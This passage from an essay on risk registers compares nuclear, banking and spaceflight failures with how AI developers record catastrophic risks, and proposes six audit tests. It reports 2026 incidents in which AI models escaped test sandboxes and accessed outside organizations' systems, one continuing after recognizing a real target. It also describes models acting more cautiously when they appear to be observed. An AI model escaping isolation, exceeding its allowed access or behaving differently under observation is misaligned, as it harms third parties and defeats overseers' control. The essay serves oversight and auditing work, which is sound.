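Tokai No. 2 is a better test of how operators respond to the same warning. In July 2008, TEPCO's Makoto Takao briefed Japan Atomic Power, Tohoku Electric and other operators on the government's earthquake evaluation. That December, Japan Atomic Power approved a document stating that extreme flooding would disable the equipment that shuts down, cools and contains a reactor. According to Okuyama, it then fitted defences such as waterproof doors at Tokai No. 2, finishing the work in September 2009 for 33 million yen. That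 was roughly a thousandth of the likely cost of the breakwater TEPCO's engineers had sketched.

TEPCO's February 2008 slides for senior executives listed similar measures: waterproofing buildings, sealing doors and pipe openings, and keeping spare pump motors. But its 2010 risk entry was still mainly about cost, while Japan Atomic Power recorded the risk of losing safety equipment and bought a control to address it.

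The tsunami never reached the main site of Tokai No. 2 in 2011, so the new waterproof doors didn't save the plant. It had a 6.1-metre seawall and faced a much lower wave than Fukushima Daiichi did, but the tsunami still disabled one emergency generator by flooding its seawater pump. A wave as high as Fukushima Daiichi's would have stood 5 metres above Tokai's main ground, and nobody knows whether the doors would have held.

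TEPCO ran Fukushima Daini under the same risk system as Daiichi, 12 kilometres away, so Daini's survival shows how much luck mattered. The tsunami flooded part of the site and disabled most of the emergency generators and seawater pumps, but one outside power line survived, so operators could read their instruments. Workers replaced damaged motors, laid nearly 9 kilometres of temporary cable, and brought all four reactors to cold shutdown by 15 March. The National Research Council thinks the outcome could have been far worse if that line had failed.

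Even at Daiichi, Units 5 and 6 survived because one air-cooled generator kept running and supplied both. These units were also easier to cool because they had been shut down for inspection before the earthquake. Still, every reactor that lost some of its normal power but avoided a meltdown had another working source, while Units 1 to 3 lost nearly all of their power sources.

### Which lessons hold up

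| Lesson | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Look at gross exposure and check credit ratings independently | Eleven financial firms | Supported by supervisors' judgment |
| Give risk officers rank and influence | 72 American banking groups | Supported, but the cause is uncertain |
| Keep backup power that one flood can't disable | Reactors on the same coast | Supported by a few cases |
| Plan for a long closure of funding markets | Eleven financial firms | Sensible, but failing to do so was common |
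| Record the worst harm a hazard could do | TEPCO and Japan Atomic Power | Led to a better response, which the tsunami didn't test |
| Review accepted risks and waivers | None | Rests on disasters alone |
| Keep using the register once work starts | None | Rests on disasters alone |

A lesson drawn only from disasters can still be right. NASA broke its own definition of an accepted risk, and BP's engineers couldn't benefit from a register they had stopped using. But disasters alone can't show how much such faults raise the chance of an accident. NASA also flew dozens of safe missions while many of its waivers went unreviewed.

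## What AI developers record as catastrophic risks and who can inspect it

Developers of the most capable AI models publish policies that list catastrophic risks and the company's response to each. Some also publish regular reports on how much risk remains. Together, these documents serve as a risk register. AI developers haven't had a disaster on the scale the documents describe, so outsiders can read them without already knowing which risks were missed.

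Most entries describe a capability threshold, something a model might become able to do, such as helping a person with a science degree make a biological weapon. A model that reaches the threshold requires stronger controls. Such an entry describes the model in detail but may leave out whether the harm would occur in a test, inside the company or after release.

### What three developers list

Three leading developers set out their lists in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

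| Developer and version | Catastrophic risks listed | Who accepts the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Known types of chemical and biological weapons; new types; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group |
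| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; models that undermine human control | A corporate governance body |

Anthropic reserves its list for extreme harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". To change the list, the company has to change its policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors.

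Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, which rates the risk that remains after its controls. In August 2026 it raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026).

Anthropic's policy sets no separate threshold for cyberattacks. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls it odd to leave them out of the main threats but accepts that a cyberattack alone might not be catastrophic enough to qualify.

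OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches the "High" level in a tracked capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

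Requiring a measurable harm lets OpenAI tie each rule to a test, but it excludes dangers that nobody can test for yet. OpenAI puts some of these dangers on a second list for further research. In 2025 that list included models that act for long periods without direction and models that undermine their own safeguards.

Google DeepMind identifies ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum capability each would require. It calls these thresholds critical capability levels.

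At Anthropic and OpenAI, the executives who want to release a model also decide whether its remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic's board and trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve it only if the company relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models create much of the danger anyway. OpenAI's leaders can reject the advisory group's recommendations, although a board committee oversees them. NASA's shuttle program had a similar conflict when it controlled both launch dates and safety waivers. Most of the people at greatest risk from an AI catastrophe would be outside the companies developing it.

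### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter have to consider four risks and look for others. The four are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the company's legal duties, lists the same four risks. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its main framework a year earlier, so the law seems to have brought back a related risk, manipulation. But OpenAI sets three severity levels for each of the other risks and none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory".

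Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (The Next Web, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The law doesn't require an independent audit. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

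California counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's main framework sets a much higher threshold for "severe". An accident that caused $5 billion in damage and hurt nobody could count as catastrophic under the company's legal framework but would fall far short of "severe" under its main one.

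The legal definition of catastrophic risk covers harm from developing, storing and using a model as well as from releasing it, so harm from a test could count. OpenAI's legal framework is narrower in practice, because it covers released models but includes internal ones only "in some cases", when they might get around human oversight.

### What outsiders may see

Anthropic shows outside reviewers much more of its risk reports than it shows the public. They receive the parts they are reviewing with only the cuts that Anthropic needs to obey the law or protect its legal rights. They assess whether the public version hides anything important and can publish their disagreements. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust has to approve them.

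A full review is required only when a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the cuts would stop an outside expert from judging the report's conclusions. The trust can request a review at other times, but thezvi notes that it didn't for the August report.

In one section of its February report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed that section using non-public material and concluded that the report didn't adequately support the claim.

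A reviewer who receives a complete report still sees only what its authors chose to include. Anthropic expects to spend "some time" answering reviewers' questions, but its policy gives them no right to search its test records. Anthropic also commits in the policy to a third-party review about once a year, which checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right.

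OpenAI makes fewer promises. It arranges outside testing when it thinks a release warrants it and when the testing is "available and feasible". It may shorten or redact the results it publishes. Employees can ask for a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, but the full reports stay internal.

Much of what the public knows therefore depends on what the companies choose to disclose. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, makes this point about Anthropic's reports while welcoming them. Self-reporting can still reveal embarrassing facts. Anthropic's August report disclosed that over eleven months the company had handled 133 million exchanges with contractors without its bioweapon filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Biological weapons were on Anthropic's list throughout,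 so an auditor who checked only the list would have missed the problem.

### The 2026 incidents

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In response, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. Anthropic had found four such incidents by September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

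OpenAI says its models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic says its models used an internet connection that was open because of a misunderstanding with the partner that built the tests. Anthropic's models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, so they treated real systems as part of the exercise.

Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That explanation is only partly convincing, because one model recognized that its target was real and continued anyway. A newer model stopped when it reached the same conclusion.

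The first three incidents involved six runs, or about 1 in 23,500 of those Anthropic checked. A reviewer who scored each run separately might have dismissed the risk, just as a reviewer assessing a single oil installation might dismiss the risk of a rare accident.

### What OpenAI had recorded

OpenAI's framework had mentioned this kind of escape 15 months earlier, in a cybersecurity entry that described models that could bypass "sandboxing or monitoring services". Sandboxing means running a model in an environment isolated from other systems. An engineer could have used that entry to choose and test a control, so OpenAI's register did cover the escape.

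In the entry, however, OpenAI worried that such a model could weaken OpenAI's ability to track other risks, and didn't mention damage to an outside company during a test. It required safeguards against misaligned models for "large-scale internal deployment" but didn't specify whether tests counted. A break-in at one company would also fall well below OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

In its legal framework, OpenAI promised to run models in sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections, but it listed this promise under "insider threats", alongside staff screening and training. A sandbox can't be the only control against a model that can escape from sandboxes, because somebody also has to notice the escape.

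OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring hadn't covered every run in which models used tools. The company had concentrated on internal use of its most advanced models and on their main training runs, which it considered riskiest.

The escape is best labeled "unmitigated", because OpenAI had recorded the danger but its controls were inadequate. The harm to Hugging Face was partly misclassified, since the entry treated an escape mainly as a problem for OpenAI. If "internal deployment" didn't include tests, that harm was arguably absent from the register.

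### What Anthropic had recorded

Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April 2026. Version 3.1 of its policy applied from 2 April and version 3.2 from 29 April (Anthropic, 2026). The company changed some definitions and procedures between February and July, but its changelog records no new category of risk, so its April list of risks had no separate entry for cyberattacks.

The closest entry covered misaligned models that operate in high-stakes settings with "extensive access to sensitive assets" and could commit sabotage, making a later global catastrophe much more likely. The models in these tests had no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems and did far less damage.

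Anthropic's list of catastrophic risks did not include harm to outsiders during a test. Anthropic has since accepted that the thinking behind this omission was too narrow. It wrote that advanced agents without access to sensitive information "nevertheless present a substantial threat on their own", and that it needed to change how it models such threats.

Anthropic could fairly reply that the list was never meant to cover every danger. Under its policy, other documents deal with lesser harms, and an internal security register may have included a test mistakenly connected to the internet, though outsiders can't check. But Anthropic cited the incidents when it raised its misalignment rating in August, so it evidently thought they were relevant to a catastrophic risk.

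Anthropic was better prepared for the same behaviour after release. It runs these tests without the safeguards it uses on its public models because it wants to measure everything a model can do. It says those safeguards would have blocked what happened. During testing, safety depended on isolation, but nobody had properly checked that the tests were isolated. Anthropic's list of measures that could have helped includes checking every internet connection beforehand and monitoring the tests in real time, neither of which required predicting how a model would behave.

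Anthropic emphasizes that it found the incidents itself and that the organizations it reached hadn't noticed them. According to a follow-up letter to Anthropic, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the earliest incident went undetected for about three months, and Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Both accounts are accurate, but the letter's is more useful for judging the controls because Anthropic's routine monitoring hadn't flagged the incidents.

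### What changed afterwards

Both developers strengthened their controls quickly. OpenAI paused some training and now requires monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates its more capable models with tools. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person.

The written lists were slower to change. In August OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic's report that month still listed three main threats: misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The report covered the period up to 15 July, before Anthropic discovered the incidents, which may partly explain why the list had not changed.

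Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Act has much the same gap as Anthropic's list, because it covers a model after release but not the tests before release.

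## Audit tests that the cases suggest for AI registers

Before July 2026, an auditor might have found little wrong if they checked only that OpenAI had an entry for escaping models and that Anthropic had followed its own policy. To find the faults, they would have needed evidence from outside the register, such as test logs, internal studies and conversations with engineers. The earlier disasters suggest six tests that use this kind of evidence.

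### Assumptions that could fail for months

Northern Rock depended on borrowing, but none of its 20 scenarios had every funding market closed for months. An auditor can look for similar gaps by listing what an organization depends on and asking, for each item, to see a scenario in which it fails for three months or more. If nobody can produce that scenario, the register is missing that failure.

An AI developer might depend on these assumptions:

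- Test environments have no route to the internet.
- Outside partners set up those environments correctly.
- Staff would quickly notice if a model escaped.
- Nobody outside the company can copy the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

Three months is a realistic period because Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed for about that long. The auditor should also ask which assumptions could fail together, because a single shock closed all of Northern Rock's markets.

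Auditors will find it easier to start from assumptions than from a catalogue of risks. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) describes an MIT repository of many hundreds of risks from 74 frameworks as too large for planning an audit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) recommends recording assumptions in the register, along with the methods used to identify risks and any later changes, so developers that follow it would already have some of the assumptions on file.

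*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for managing AI agents, suggests including only risks that academic research or industry case studies support. The rule keeps speculation out of a register. But Northern Rock's funding markets had never all closed at once before 2007, so a similar rule could have kept that event out of the bank's scenarios.

### Scores close to zero

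UBS treated mortgage positions as fully hedged when the hedges covered only 2% to 4% of their value. An auditor should list every exposure reported as zero or close to it, then recalculate each one without the hedge or safeguard.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a common way of planning audits, which is to concentrate on the areas with the highest residual risk. That makes sense if the residual scores are right, but at UBS it would have directed auditors away from the super senior holdings. Auditors should therefore spend some of their time on the entries with the lowest residual scores, starting with those that would score highest without their controls.

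For an AI model, recalculating means testing it with its safeguards switched off. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving auditors access to versions without safeguards so they can see how severe the consequences could be if the safeguards failed.

A low score can also come from poor measurement. Anthropic's "very low" rating for the risk from automated research in February 2026 relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "<50% chance", so even if all 16 employees had chosen it, the survey couldn't have distinguished a 1% chance from a 49% chance.

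Five employees initially gave other answers, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. One never directly answered the question, and METR found that Anthropic had counted this as a no. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based partly on its own tests and on months of public use. A score can be right even when the evidence for it is inadequate, so an auditor needs to report on the score and the evidence separately.

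The auditor should also ask for earlier scores and the reasons they changed. At Silicon Valley Bank, an auditor who asked would have learned that the reported risk fell because managers had changed an assumption.

### Harm to people recorded as something else

TEPCO recorded the risk of a tsunami in terms of fuel costs and new equipment, and BP's well team filed a well control problem under "cost". An auditor can read the harm described in each entry of an AI register and flag any hazard to people that is recorded as a cost, a delay or a regulatory problem.

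Some of these entries will be correct, since a fine for filing a form late really is a regulatory problem. To tell which ones are correct, the auditor can imagine that the cost, deadline or rule no longer exists and ask whether anyone could still get hurt. If the new tsunami standard that TEPCO feared had been cancelled, the company would have avoided the expense, but the wave could still have flooded the plant.

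At an AI developer, the suspicious phrases might be "delayed release", "bad publicity" or "regulatory inquiry". This test takes the least work of the six because the auditor needs only the register to begin. If no entry mentions harm to anyone outside the company, the auditor can report that as a finding.

### Accepted risks and their deadlines

NASA accepted the risk from foam although its own definition of an accepted risk required an understanding it didn't have. An auditor should take a random sample of accepted risks and check each against the organization's written definition. If there is no written definition, the auditor should report that first.

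The sample can be small if the fault is common. When a share f of the accepted risks has a fault, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of n is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. More than 36% of NASA's waivers had gone ten years without a review, so a random sample of seven waivers would have had about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If 10% of waivers had a fault, the auditor would need to sample 30 for the same chance.

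The auditor should also compare the due date of every promised fix with the date of the next release. NASA's tank office didn't have to explain the foam loss until after the next shuttle was due to launch. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days. At that pace, a fix due in six months will arrive after at least one release. If a fix is due after the next release, someone with authority should delay the release or sign a statement explaining why it can go ahead.

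### Missing findings and conflicting labels

TEPCO's engineers received the 15.7-metre tsunami calculation more than two years before the company's nuclear division discussed tsunamis as a cost. An auditor can look for similar cases by listing the dangers reported in internal studies and checking whether each has an entry in the register.

Reading every document isn't practical at a large AI company. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks that giving auditors a million documents is as useless as giving them none, and that they mainly need access to people. At TEPCO, asking the civil engineers which result worried them most would probably have been quicker than searching the files.

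Managers may have had good reasons to dismiss a finding, so the auditor should ask only that they enter it in the register or explain in writing why they left it out. This takes far less work than acting on every warning.

An auditor can also describe the same event to several teams separately and ask each to classify it. In 1992, one NASA office called foam loss an accepted risk, while another said it wasn't a safety issue. If teams disagree like this, the organization probably has no reliable count of such events. Agreement is less informative, because the teams may all be making the same mistake.

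### One entry put through all six tests

Suppose a developer runs 40,000 tests of its models' hacking skills each year. Its register includes several fields that *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends, such as the risk's owner, the residual risk and an action plan with a timeline.

Each step on the likelihood and impact scales is a tenfold increase. A likelihood of 1 means once in 100 years, and 3 means once a year. An impact of 2 means $100,000 in damage, and 4 means $10 million.

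| Field | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A model reaches a system outside its test | Models reach outside systems for three months before anyone notices |
| Harm | Spoiled results that cost $100,000 to replace | $10 million in damage to another organization |
| Owner | Evaluation manager | Head of security, who can stop the tests |
| Control | An isolated network, assumed always to work | The same network, with an open connection in about 2% of test setups |
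| Residual score | 1 × 2 = 2 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| Status | Accepted, with connection checks due on 30 June | No longer accepted, and testing stops until the checks are in place |

The first version has an owner, a score, a control and a deadline, so an auditor who checked only for completed fields would pass it. The six tests lead to a different result:

1. **Failed assumption:** The auditor asks what would happen if the isolation failed for three months. The team has planned only for an escape that someone notices the same day.
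2. **Missing finding:** An engineer's note from the previous autumn reports open connections in 3 of 150 test setups. The register doesn't mention it.
3. **Score near zero:** Logs show that models try to contact an outside system in 1 of every 2,000 runs, or 20 times a year. If 3 in 150 attempts succeed, that makes 0.4 escapes a year, or one every two and a half years. The nearest likelihood score is 3.
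4. **Conflicting labels:** Evaluation staff recorded two outside contacts over the past four years as "failed runs", but the security team would have called them break-ins. Two in four years is close to the 1.6 that the new estimate predicts.
5. **Harm to people:** Even if replacing the results cost nothing, another organization could still suffer a break-in. The entry needs a higher impact score and a different owner.
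6. **Accepted risk:** The developer's policy allows it to accept a risk only after testing the controls, but nobody has tested the isolation. The connection checks are also due eleven weeks after the next release, on 15 April.

The engineer's sample was small, so the true share of open setups could plausibly be from about 0.4% to 6%. Even 0.4% would mean an escape about every 12 years, far more often than the once in 100 years listed on the register.

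The developer could lower the likelihood score back to 1 by showing, with 95% confidence, that the new checks leave no more than 0.1% of setups with an open connection. That would take about 3,000 setups in a row with no open connection. If every run uses a new setup, the developer could check that many in about a month of normal testing, in an environment that a separate barrier keeps off the internet.

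### What current proposals already include

Most of these tests overlap with existing proposals for auditing AI developers.

| Test | Closest existing proposal |
|---|---|
| Failed assumptions | *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* recommends recording assumptions |
| Scores near zero | Brundage and colleagues recommend testing models without safeguards |
| Harm to people | The sample register in Gomez and colleagues describes risks but has no separate field for harm |
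| Accepted risks | Gomez and colleagues suggest looking for releases that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns |
| Missing findings | Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see internal risk assessments, incident reports and meeting notes |
| Conflicting labels | Brundage and colleagues recommend interviewing staff across several functions |

Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four levels of assurance. In a first-level audit, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months on one AI system and largely accept what the company says. The estimated cost is $300,000 to $600,000. A second-level audit takes at least several months, costs about $1 million or more, and can reveal differences between a company's policies and its practice. The six tests mostly need the second level, because they rely on internal records and interviews. The two highest levels, which aim to detect deliberate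 deception, aren't yet feasible.

An audit's agreed scope matters as much as its level. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes checking whether a company follows its safety framework from checking whether the framework is good enough. Northern Rock might have passed the first kind of check, because no rule required it to plan for a long closure of its funding markets. Guidance from the Frontier Model Forum (2025), whose members are AI developers, covers outside assessments of safety claims but leaves out broader auditing practices.

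Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that they also aim to have independent board committees review compliance by 31 January. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for finishing the audits. A company that hires its auditor on 31 December would have a month before the board review, so the directors may have few findings to discuss.

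Desai (2026) says in *Schellman CEO* that the agreement also doesn't define who is qualified to audit or what counts as independence. Her firm sells AI audits and could benefit from stricter rules, but the gap matters because a company could hire the firm that designed its controls to audit them, or exclude its most serious risks from the audit.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with about as much access as the companies' own risk teams. That access would help them find risks missing from the registers, but Krywko quotes critics who worry that evaluators would grow too friendly with the staff to criticize them. Auditors also need to be free to publish. METR's agreement with Anthropic let the company veto publication of METR's review, though Anthropic didn't use that power or remove anything.

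OpenAI has endorsed a measure that would require independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A legal duty would make audits harder to avoid, but it would need to specify what auditors must check.

### Why the tests might work for AI

The faults behind these tests depend little on the type of hazard. TEPCO and BP both recorded dangers to people as costs, although one ran nuclear plants and the other drilled for oil. UBS treated a small hedge as full protection, and Boeing assumed pilots would react quickly and correctly. An auditor could question all of these entries without being able to predict a tsunami or a market crash.

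Gomez and colleagues describe how the credit-reporting company Equifax had documented risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach. But it hadn't fixed known software weaknesses, which attackers then used. An auditor who followed up on recorded risks could have found that these weaknesses were still unfixed.

The tests would also have raised questions about OpenAI's entry on escaping models, which focused on the company's ability to track other risks. This is weaker evidence for the tests, because anyone designing them after July 2026 already knows about the escape. Failing a test is a good reason to correct an entry, but many organizations that avoided disaster might fail too.

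### Why they might not

AI developers have few serious accidents against which to check their scores, though this is changing. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust but Verify* that formerly hypothetical risks, such as models breaking into outside databases, have become documented concerns. These incidents can help a developer estimate how often test isolation fails, but they are much less useful for estimating how likely a model is to help someone build a biological weapon.

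The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) also finds little agreement on the main risks or how they might arise. A score is therefore harder to recalculate for a new capability than for an everyday operation such as running tests. Auditors can check deadlines, labels and the type of harm without estimating a probability.

AI systems also change much faster than shuttles or power stations. With a major release every 110 days, a yearly audit could be three releases out of date before the next audit. Gomez and colleagues suggest quick reviews of six to eight weeks, which would fit between releases. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusions lapse automatically when an important assumption behind them stops being true. In the invented example, a new network or a model that attempts more escapes would trigger another review.

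Models can also behave differently depending on who appears to be using them. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found models tended to answer more cautiously when users appeared to be employees of AI companies. The effects were small on average, but they could make a model seem safer in a company's tests than it is in public use.

The most persistent problem is that people may write entries to pass the tests. Brundage and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the tendency for a measure to become less useful once people have a reason to aim for it. For example, if auditors always recalculate scores of 1, managers can enter 2 instead. Managers can also satisfy a check for harm to people by adding "may harm the public" to every entry without changing any controls.

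Auditors can make this harder by choosing samples without warning and comparing entries with logs, contracts and interviews. An internal audit team could do this throughout the year, but *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) warns that senior managers can gain control of such a team. Outside auditors are less exposed to that risk unless the same managers choose and pay them and decide what they may examine.
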